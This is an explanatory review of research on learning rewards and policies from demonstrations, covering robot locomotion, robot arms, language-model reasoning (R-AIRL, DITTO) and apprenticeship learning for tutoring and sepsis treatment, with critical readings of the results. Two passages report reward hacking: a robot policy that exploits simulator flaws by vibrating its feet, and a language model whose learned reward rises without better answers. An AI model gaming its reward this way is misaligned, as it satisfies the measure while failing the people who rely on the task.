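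Abbeel, Coates and Ng later used demonstrations to learn the path the helicopter should follow, in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010). Their pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept the best five or so. The algorithm treated each recording as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of the flight the pilot had intended. It alternated between aligning the recordings in time and estimating the intended flight. It could also use advice, such as that the helicopter should stay in one place during a flip.

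The aligned recordings also improved the learner's model of how the helicopter responds at each point in the manoeuvre. The learner had started with a rougher model, built from 20 minutes of other flight data and used for every manoeuvre. The reward was still a hand-chosen penalty for straying from the intended path. A fairly wide range of penalties worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred path almost exactly.

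The group's earlier controllers followed paths that people specified by hand. During rolls on the spot, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position was about 4.6 metres with the old method and 2.3 metres with the new one. The new method also used a better model of the helicopter, so the learned path may account for only part of the improvement.

The "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, is stronger evidence for learning the path. Abbeel and colleagues had tried extensively to write a path for it by hand and failed every time, but the learned path worked on the first flight. They attribute the failures to the complex relationship between pitch, thrust and sideways motion, which makes it extremely hard to write down a path the helicopter can follow.

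### Four and a half seconds of a dog

Adversarial motion priors (AMP) combine both kinds of reward. A designer writes a simple reward for the task, and a discriminator learns a reward for style from recordings of natural movement. Peng and colleagues developed the method in 2021 for computer animation. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied it to the A1, a four-legged robot, with the weights

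reward = 0.35 × task reward + 0.65 × style reward

The task reward depends only on how closely the robot follows a commanded speed and turning rate. For the style reward, the discriminator looks at two successive states and outputs a number D. Training pushes D towards 1 for movements in the recordings and towards −1 for the robot's own. The style reward is then

max{ 0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4 }

The reward is 1 for a movement that clearly resembles the recordings, 0 for one that clearly doesn't, and 0.75 when the discriminator's output, D, is 0, which means it doesn't classify the movement either way. The discriminator scores each short movement separately, so the robot doesn't have to follow the recordings in order and can change its gait to suit the task.

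The recordings consisted of 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd that paced, trotted, cantered and turned on the spot. The robot's policy makes 30 decisions a second, so this equals 135 steps, compared with about 200 in the four demonstrations that Ho and Ermon used for GAIL. However, the robot needed four billion steps of practice, or about 4.2 years of simulated time, which took 16 hours on one graphics card.

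Escontrela and colleagues compared this with the task reward alone and with a hand-designed reward from another team. The hand-designed reward had 13 style terms, mostly penalties for problems such as collisions and sudden changes in action. The table shows the speeds the robot reached in simulation when commanded to move at four speeds, along with its cost of transport, which is the power it used divided by the product of its weight and speed.

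| Style reward | Told 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the dog | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 0.93 to 1.12 |
| Hand-designed | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 1.37 to 1.54 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 | 5.18 to 14.03 |

The learned and hand-designed styles both missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 m/s. The robot was always a little slow with the learned style and a little fast with the hand-designed one. The learned style used 21% to 32% less energy, depending on the speed.

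The policy with no style reward was the most accurate of the three, with an average error of only 0.02 m/s, so anyone scoring them on the task reward would have chosen it. But it was too dangerous to use, because it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and could have damaged a real robot.

Energy use is a fairer measure because neither reward includes it directly, though the hand-designed one has a small penalty for torque. A larger penalty might have narrowed the gap, but Escontrela and colleagues don't report trying to retune that reward. They suggest that the learned reward saves energy because it comes from the motion of a dog, whose gaits evolution has made efficient. Demonstrations from a less efficient animal would presumably have produced a less efficient gait in the robot.

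The experiment shows that a very short recording can replace a long list of penalties for bad movement. A person still wrote the task reward and chose its weight, so the experiment doesn't show that a recording can replace the goal.

### Better motion priors

AMP remains a standard method for comparison. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found it to be the strongest of the existing methods it tested for keeping a humanoid robot walking after a push. ADP's discriminator scores momentum and contact forces instead of the robot's poses. With it, the robot withstood a 16.7% stronger push at an 80% success rate and recovered in about half the time. The reference movements came from trajectory optimisation, which calculates good movements from a model of the robot, so the reward was learned without an expert's recordings.

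Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *PDM* that when software converts recorded human movements to a robot's body, the feet may slide or sink into the floor. The discriminator can learn to detect these flaws instead of assessing the style, leaving the robot with little useful reward. PDM trains a second policy to follow the recordings as closely as the simulated physics allows, and uses that policy's movements as the positive examples. This fixes the data but requires another reward, for following the recordings.

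Other researchers have replaced the discriminator. *FMP* (2026) describes a group of methods that train a generative model on the recordings in advance and derive the style reward from it. One of these methods, Score-Matching Motion Priors, can use the same frozen model to provide rewards for several tasks.

### Five demonstrations on a real robot arm

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, tested a learned reward on a real robot arm under fairly even conditions. Their method, FLORA, learns from five demonstrations per task. It tracks points on the gripper and the objects, and a language model writes a program that uses these points to estimate progress on the task. An optimiser then sets the numbers in the program. FLORA favours programs whose estimates rise steadily during the demonstrations and identify the correct stage of the task.

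The robot's reward is 1 when a classifier recognises success, plus a bonus for increases in estimated progress. The bonus is a form of potential shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

The comparison used the same learning algorithm and training time for three rewards: the success classifier alone, FLORA, and ReWiND, which is a reward model that had also trained on a large collection of robot recordings. The table shows successes out of 20 attempts after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training.

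| Task | Success classifier alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

The success rate measures what the classifier rewards, so the scoring should favour the classifier. FLORA still scored higher, probably because the success reward was too sparse, as it was in Dong and colleagues' robot-arm tests.

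Xu and colleagues also reused the box-opening reward, without retraining it, for boxes in new positions, boxes of a different size and colour, and a new camera angle. After 30 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts in each case. It never succeeded with the classifier alone.

Comparing the learned reward with a hand-designed reward for progress would have been a harder test. The simulated tasks in the same paper come with such rewards, but Xu and colleagues used them to check how well FLORA ranked good and bad runs, and trained their policies on learned or sparse rewards. The total number of demonstrations was also higher than five, since the policy started with another 5 for the box and the peg, and 20 for the bulb.

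A few successful demonstrations also may not show what failure looks like. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network, the network's estimates followed the progress of successful runs almost perfectly, but it was much worse than the program at ranking successes above failures. With fewer than five demonstrations, the program ranked runs as well as before when the objects were in familiar positions, but did worse when they moved.

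Equipment can also make demonstrations poor. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) gives the example of a joystick that can move a robot arm only within a plane. Its method infers a reward for progress from such demonstrations, which lets the robot find quicker movements. With this method, a real arm completed its task in 12 seconds, ten times faster than with behaviour cloning. Finishing time is a suitable neutral measure, but this result does not show how the method compares with hand-designed rewards.

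### Inferring a reward from worked solutions

A language model can also learn from demonstrations. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A demonstration is a question with an expert's worked solution. Supervised fine-tuning on such solutions is behaviour cloning. The usual alternative is a hand-designed reward, which a program gives the model if its final answer is correct.

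Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), which researchers introduced in 2025, learns a reward for the reasoning. It repeats three steps:

1. The language model writes several solutions to each question.
2. A discriminator learns to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's that reach the same answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's with deliberate mistakes, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.
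3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the discriminator.

The discriminator can score the whole solution, each stretch of 15 tokens or each token. R-AIRL was tested with all three types of scoring on three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B). The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MedReason (medical exams). These experiments did not test learning from few demonstrations, since the medical data alone had about 7,000 training questions.

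The table shows the percentage of new questions the models answered correctly on the first attempt, averaged over the three models.

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |
| R-AIRL, one score per solution | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| R-AIRL, one score per 15 tokens | 78.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 |
| R-AIRL, one score per token | 64.2 | 45.6 | 71.2 |
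| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On average, though, its gain was large only in school mathematics, and it did about as well as fine-tuning or worse on the other two benchmarks. Llama3.1-8B did better with fine-tuning on both of those.

The reward for correct answers gave the best result in all nine combinations. The test is biased towards this reward, because the score is the percentage of correct answers. That bias matters less for exam questions than it would for a robot's walk, because a correct answer is most of what people want from a response to an exam question.

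R-AIRL also depends on having the expert's answers. In a test with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on GSM8K was 56% when the discriminator could use agreement with the expert's answer and 31% when it couldn't. Anyone who has those answers could instead reward the model with a program that checks them, which worked better. R-AIRL would be most useful for questions whose answers a program can't easily compare, such as how to word a difficult letter, but there it would lose the signal that helped most in this test.

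### When the reward rises but the answers don't improve

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MMLU-Pro, its learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting improvement in its answers. This happened more often when the discriminator scored smaller pieces of text. With a score for every token, the model ended at 43.8%, compared with 48.1% for fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the model with per-token scores reached only 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

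R-AIRL's developers suggest that scoring every token magnifies the discriminator's errors. They also found that a discriminator can learn to reward solutions for looking like the expert's. Adding the comparison of answers and the deliberate mistakes raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.54 and reduced its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

Nobody could detect this problem from the learned reward alone. The developers noticed it because they could check the answers. They also used correct answers on validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep. Someone with only demonstrations would need some other independent test.

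The learned reward is also useful outside training. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the failed version of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, but the resulting accuracy of 55.7% was still below what fine-tuning achieved with a single attempt.

A score for every token can also help locate a mistake, which a check of the final answer can't do. The developers inserted one error into each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. With Llama3.1-8B as the discriminator, that fall was within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

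### Fewer than ten examples of someone's writing

No program can check whether an email sounds like its supposed author. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of task with DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten examples.

DITTO first fine-tunes the language model briefly on the examples. The model then writes responses to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes the person would prefer each example to the model's responses to that prompt. With seven examples and ten responses to each prompt, this gives 70 comparisons without asking the person anything else. After each round of training, the model writes new responses, and DITTO adds them to the earlier ones.

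In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons are between an example and a response from the current model, and 20% are between an example and an older response. The other 10% are between two of the model's own responses, where the newer one counts as better. The comparisons with older responses are meant to reduce overfitting.

DITTO doesn't train a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation, which treats a response y to a prompt x as having the reward

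r(x, y) = α log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

apart from a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and α controls how strongly training keeps the two together. The probability that the person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. Training makes the assumed preferences as probable as possible.

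For example, suppose α = 1 and the model has become four times as likely as the reference model to write the person's email, and half as likely to write its own earlier attempt. The rewards are log 4 and log ½, so d is log 8 and the probability that the person prefers their own email is 8/9.

Shaikh and colleagues applied DITTO to Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on emails, blog posts and articles by particular authors. Its average win rate, the percentage of head-to-head comparisons it won, was 11 percentage points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning and 33.4 points higher than that of putting the examples in the prompt. It was also 18 points higher than that of GPT-4, a much larger model, with the examples in its prompt.

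In a further study, 16 people edited emails that GPT-4 had written, and DITTO learned from the edited versions. Its win rate was 12 points higher than that of fine-tuning and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants wrote themselves. A prompt is the closest thing here to a hand-designed reward, since it is a person's attempt to describe what they want. These people communicated their preferences better by editing a few emails than by writing prompts.

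Shaikh and colleagues also found that DITTO needed about a tenth as much data from each person as a method that asks people to choose between pairs of responses. But DITTO assumes that a person's examples are always better than the model's responses, so if the model writes a better email than the person did, DITTO trains it to write fewer like it.

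## Trials with human demonstrators in classrooms and hospitals

DITTO's assumption about the quality of its examples would be riskier if the demonstrators were students, who make mistakes as they learn. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied apprenticeship learning to the choices of students and hospital clinicians. A computer recorded these choices while the students studied and the clinicians treated patients, whereas the 11 people in Trinh and colleagues' user study were trying to teach a machine.

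In classrooms and hospitals, an algorithm can't learn by trial and error, because trying out bad treatments on patients would be unethical and nobody has a simulator that reproduces how students learn. It has to learn offline, from data already recorded, which rules out most methods that match an expert's behaviour.

The student recordings come from Pyrenees, a program that teaches probability to undergraduates. Students take a test, work through 12 problems and take a final test. For ten of the problems, they choose whether to solve the problem alone, study a worked example or solve it with the program.

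### Adding a model of the states to cloning

Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, introduced the method on which most of Islam's work builds. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) starts from cloning. A network gives each action a score f(s, a), and the softmax formula, with β = 1 and these scores in place of Q, turns them into probabilities π(a | s). Adding the same number to every score in a state doesn't change these probabilities. EDM uses this spare freedom to model how often the expert visits each state:

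ρ(s) ∝ Σ_b exp f(s, b)

Suppose two actions score 1 and 0 in one state, and 3 and 2 in another. The first action has a 73% probability in both states, but the model treats the second state as 7.4 times as common.

Training minimises the usual cloning loss plus a second loss, which raises ρ for states in the demonstrations and lowers it for states that the model generates. To generate a state, the method starts from a random one and repeatedly moves it towards higher ρ, with some noise. Training doesn't require practice in the environment or knowledge of it.

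GAIL and similar methods compare the expert's states with those the learner's policy reaches. EDM can't do that, and nothing ties its model of the states to those its policy would reach. For any policy π and any state frequencies ρ, the function f(s, a) = log π(a | s) + log ρ(s) fits both perfectly. The second loss, which trains the state model, can therefore help only by training one network on two related tasks, which may lead it to learn useful patterns from a small dataset. Jarrett and colleagues compare this to multitask learning and acknowledge that the generated states "can only be so useful".

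In tests on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, energy-based distribution matching (EDM) learned from 1 to 15 demonstrations. It performed about as well as or better than behavioral cloning and three other offline methods, with the largest gains when there were few demonstrations.

EDM produces a policy but no usable reward. In principle, one could treat its scores as action values and derive a reward from them, as with IQ-Learn, but the overall level of the scores in a state reflects how often the expert visited that state, not future reward.

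### Grouping students by their choices

Some students want to learn as much as possible, while others want to finish quickly. EM-EDM, which Islam applied to the student recordings, sorts demonstrators into groups by alternating between two steps:

1. Calculate how probable each student's choices are under each group's policy. Combine this with the group's size to get the probability that the student belongs to it.
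2. Retrain each group's policy with EDM, giving more weight to its likeliest members, and update the group sizes.

For example, suppose there are two equally large groups of students, one whose policy is to solve problems alone 80% of the time and one whose policy is to do so 30% of the time. A student who solves eight of ten problems alone has a 99.5% chance of belonging to the first group, but a student who solves six alone has only a 71% chance.

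Islam interprets the groups as students with different reward functions, but EM-EDM never calculates a reward. It groups students whose choices a single policy predicts well, so two students with the same goal but different habits could end up in different groups.

THEMES, which Yang, Islam and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the policy change partway through a recording. It cuts each recording into stretches in which measurements such as accuracy, hint use and time per step follow a similar pattern. EM-EDM then groups these stretches instead of whole students. Next, an IRL step estimates a coarse reward for each combination of state type and policy. THEMES uses this reward to improve the cuts, then repeats the process.

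In Islam's student data, THEMES found six types of state and three policies. One student stayed in one type of state throughout, while another moved through types 2, 6, 1, 2, 6 and 3. Islam takes the second student's moves as a sign of changing intentions, but they show more directly that the student's situation changed. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Capturing Evolving Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2026), which reports this work, lists its limited interpretation of the changing rewards as a weakness.

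### Predicting the choices of 53 students

Islam first tested EM-EDM on 128 students from spring 2021 and spring 2022. To choose good demonstrations, Islam divided the students into thirds by score on each test and kept those who rose to a higher third or stayed in the top one. This left 53 students, 22 of whom were in the top third both times. These students may have done well despite their choices, so their scores don't show that they were experts.

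The task was to predict which of the three options a student chose, given 142 measurements of the student's progress. The table shows accuracy and AUC, which measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one test, each method trained on four-fifths of the students and predicted the choices of the rest. In a harder test, each method trained on the 24 students from 2021 and predicted the choices of the 29 from 2022.

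| Method | Accuracy, both years mixed (%) | AUC | Accuracy, 2021 to 2022 (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-EDM | 79.5 | 0.877 | 74.5 | 0.871 |
| EDM | 73.7 | 0.836 | 66.9 | 0.789 |
| GAIL | 38.7 | 0.515 | 39.3 | 0.522 |
| CQL | 37.6 | 0.526 | 32.1 | 0.506 |
| AIRL | 36.5 | 0.533 | 34.1 | 0.517 |
| Cloning | 35.4 | 0.508 | 32.8 | 0.501 |
| CQL-T | 29.6 | 0.454 | 21.7 | 0.391 |

CQL and CQL-T are deep reinforcement learning policies trained with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. CQL learned from recordings of 2,716 students and CQL-T from recordings of 1,819. In these recordings, the program made the choices, often at random. CQL's reward was how much students learned, and CQL-T's also favoured finishing quickly. Neither policy was trained to predict what students would choose, so their low scores don't show that they would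 teach badly.

It is harder to explain why cloning did little better than picking one of three options at random, since EDM is cloning with one extra loss. Jarrett and colleagues found a far smaller gap on hospital records, where cloning predicted the use of ventilators with an AUC of 0.914 and EDM with 0.922. Islam suggests that the student data are too noisy for the simpler methods. Cloning may also have been poorly tuned, and the dissertation writes cloning's loss as a squared error, which is unusual for picking among categories. GAIL and AIRL are also weak baselines here, because they are designed to learn by practising.

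The remaining comparison, between EM-EDM and EDM, suggests that grouping students helps. But the formula that assigns a student to a group uses the student's choices. If the test assigned new students to groups using the same choices the policy then had to predict, it would overstate the benefit, and the dissertation doesn't make clear how the test avoided this. Two of the five groups found in the 2021 data also had only two students each.

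THEMES did even better in a later test with 89 selected students from four semesters. When trained on earlier semesters and tested on later ones, it predicted students' choices with 76.3% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for EM-EDM and 65.6% for EDM. Its best result was an AUC of 0.899, when it learned from only 18 students in spring 2021 and predicted the choices of the next spring's students.

However, the studies chose different numbers of "expert" students from the same spring 2021 class, with 24 in the first study, 18 in this one and 33 in a third.

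### When imperfect demonstrations help

Discarding everyone else wastes most of the data. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026) introduced HALIDE, a version of THEMES that keeps the weaker students but gives their choices less weight. Kim and colleagues' theory of imperfect experts needs a limit on how much return each one loses, whereas HALIDE needs only a score for how well each student did. Its weight for a student is

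weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−αz))

where z is the student's learning gain, measured in standard deviations from the average, and α controls how sharply the weights differ. With α = 3, a student one standard deviation above average counts 20 times as much as a student one below.

Islam tested this on 244 students from five semesters, 94 of them selected as experts. The table shows how accurately each method predicted students' choices in a later semester. HALIDE is the version of THEMES with weights.

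| Method | Experts only (%) | All students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| EDM with weights | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| THEMES | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| THEMES with weights | 73.8 | 77.6 |

THEMES performed worse when the weaker students were added without ranking, but better when they were weighted. Plain EDM improved when it got the extra students, and weighting them didn't help it. Islam's conclusion that unranked imperfect data lower performance was therefore true only of THEMES. The averages come from only four train-and-test splits, with standard deviations of seven to nine percentage points, and several of the methods did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

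The hospital results were also mixed. Unranked data lowered THEMES's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.696 to 0.654 at one hospital system but raised it slightly on the other two datasets.

### Predicting what clinicians will do

The hospital records concern septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Islam used three datasets, each with equal numbers of visits with and without shock:

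| Dataset | Patients | Visits used |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Intensive care, 2001 to 2012 | 8,188 |
| Mayo Clinic | Hospital patients, 2013 to 2015 | 5,110 |
| Christiana Care (CCHS) | Hospital patients, 2013 to 2015 | 3,726 |

Each state consists of 14 measurements, such as heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count. At any given moment, about 80% of them are missing at Mayo and CCHS, and 50% in MIMIC-III, so Islam filled the gaps with the last known value or the average. The learner then predicted the clinicians' treatment decisions. The table shows the AUC for these predictions.

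| Method | MIMIC-III | Mayo | CCHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| EDM | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.553 |
| EM-EDM | 0.779 | 0.597 | 0.605 |
| THEMES | 0.935 | 0.645 | 0.614 |
| CCHAL | 0.934 | 0.670 | 0.693 |

CCHAL, Islam's extension of HALIDE, weights each decision separately and also learns from cases that ended in shock. Its lead over THEMES at CCHS is doubtful because THEMES scored 0.725 there in the HALIDE experiments. The dissertation says that CCHAL also outperforms HALIDE, but the main comparison omits HALIDE, which scored 0.700 at CCHS.

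Even a perfect score would show only that the learner predicts clinicians well. If clinicians treat some patients too late, a learner that treats them equally late scores perfectly. One patient at CCHS first received treatment 486 minutes after arriving. THEMES would have started after 92 minutes and CCHAL after 65. Islam presents these earlier starts as a prompter response to early warning signs, but they count as mistakes in an accuracy score. Nobody knows how this patient would have fared with treatment seven hours earlier. Earlier treatment isn't always better. Islam cites research that links unnecessarily broad antibiotics to more deaths among patients with sepsis.

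Comparing patients whose clinicians agreed with the learner to those whose clinicians didn't would not show whether the learner's policy helps patients, because sicker patients get different treatment and clinicians notice things that the 14 measurements leave out. The label for septic shock also depends partly on treatment. A visit can qualify because the patient received a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, so giving the drug early could cause the visit to be recorded as a "failure". Testing whether a policy helps patients would require a trial in which clinicians used its advice.

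### The classroom trial

Islam did run such a trial with students. In spring 2026, Islam randomly assigned 114 computer science undergraduates to three groups and gave them Pyrenees as homework. Of these, 109 started the program and 104 finished. The group sizes below count those who finished:

- In the StuEDM group (39 students), students chose how to tackle each problem, and an EDM policy overrode any choice it disagreed with. The policy had learned from the choices of 244 earlier students, weighted as in HALIDE.
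- The StuCQL group (39) worked the same way, but with a CQL policy trained on 2,716 students over 13 semesters to maximise learning gain.
- In the "Expert" group (26), the program picked one of the three options at random.

The last group's name is misleading because specialists designed the three options but didn't decide when to use them. The trial therefore doesn't compare a learned policy with a teacher's judgement. The closest thing to a hand-designed reward is CQL's learning gain, which StuEDM also uses in its weights.

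Islam left out 35 students with perfect scores on the first test, since they had no room to improve. This reduced the Expert group to 16, so Islam added 11 students from the same condition a year earlier. The final groups had 27 Expert, 27 StuCQL and 26 StuEDM students.

All three groups improved. In the table, normalised gain is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. The "similar problems" test uses familiar types of problem with new details. The last three columns give p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the policies had no effect.

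| Measure | Expert | StuCQL | StuEDM | p, all three groups | p, StuEDM over Expert | p, StuEDM over StuCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final test (p-values adjusted for first test) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Similar problems | 88.5% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 0.204 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| Normalised gain | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.111 |
| Normalised gain, similar problems | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.196 | 0.038 | 0.117 |
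| Gain with a square-root adjustment | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.114 |

StuEDM had the highest average on every measure, and its students scored about six percentage points higher on the final test. But none of the statistical tests across all three groups was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Islam relies instead on the pairwise tests in the last two columns, where StuEDM beat Expert on four measures and beat StuCQL on one.

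Those tests are one-sided, so they check only whether StuEDM did better. Islam says the comparisons were planned and follow earlier work on Pyrenees. A two-sided test, which also allows for StuEDM doing worse, would roughly double each p-value. The p-value for the one significant result against StuCQL would rise to 0.096, while three of the four significant results against Expert would stay below 0.05. None of the ten comparisons would be significant after a standard Bonferroni correction. The five measures also overlap heavily, so they aren't five separate pieces of evidence.

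The comparison with Expert has another problem, because 11 of its 27 students were not randomly assigned. Islam checked that the two years' students had similar first-test scores and spent similar amounts of time, but such checks can miss differences between groups this small. The result could also depend on which 11 students Islam drew at random from the 35 who were eligible, a problem that using all 35 would have avoided.

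One student can greatly change a group's average normalised gain. A student who falls from 95% to 80% has a gain of −3, which was the lowest value in the Expert group. Removing one student with that gain would raise the group's average from 0.33 to 0.46.

The comparison with StuCQL involves only students from the 2026 trial, so it is cleaner, though less conclusive. The two policies taught very differently:

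| | StuCQL | StuEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Choices overridden | 67% | 28% |
| Problems solved alone | 23% | 82% |
| Worked examples | 77% | 16% |
| Problems solved together | 0% | 2% |
| Average time in the program | 1.11 hours | 1.52 hours |

StuEDM students spent 37% longer in the program, a significant difference even on a two-sided test. Islam counts this as a sign of engagement. Solving a problem usually takes longer than reading a solution, and the extra time may also explain why these students learned more. Islam suggests repeating the trial with equal time for each group.

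StuEDM's policy was trained on data from one-eleventh as many students as StuCQL's, which is encouraging for anyone with limited data. But the policies also differed in their algorithms and in whether students or the program had made the recorded choices, so the trial can't show which difference mattered. No policy in the trial was trained on data from fewer than 244 students.

The results would have been easier to interpret with a group of students who chose freely, which would have shown whether overriding their choices helped at all. A group that had to solve every problem alone would also have been useful. StuEDM came close to requiring this, so a simple rule might have worked just as well as a learned policy.
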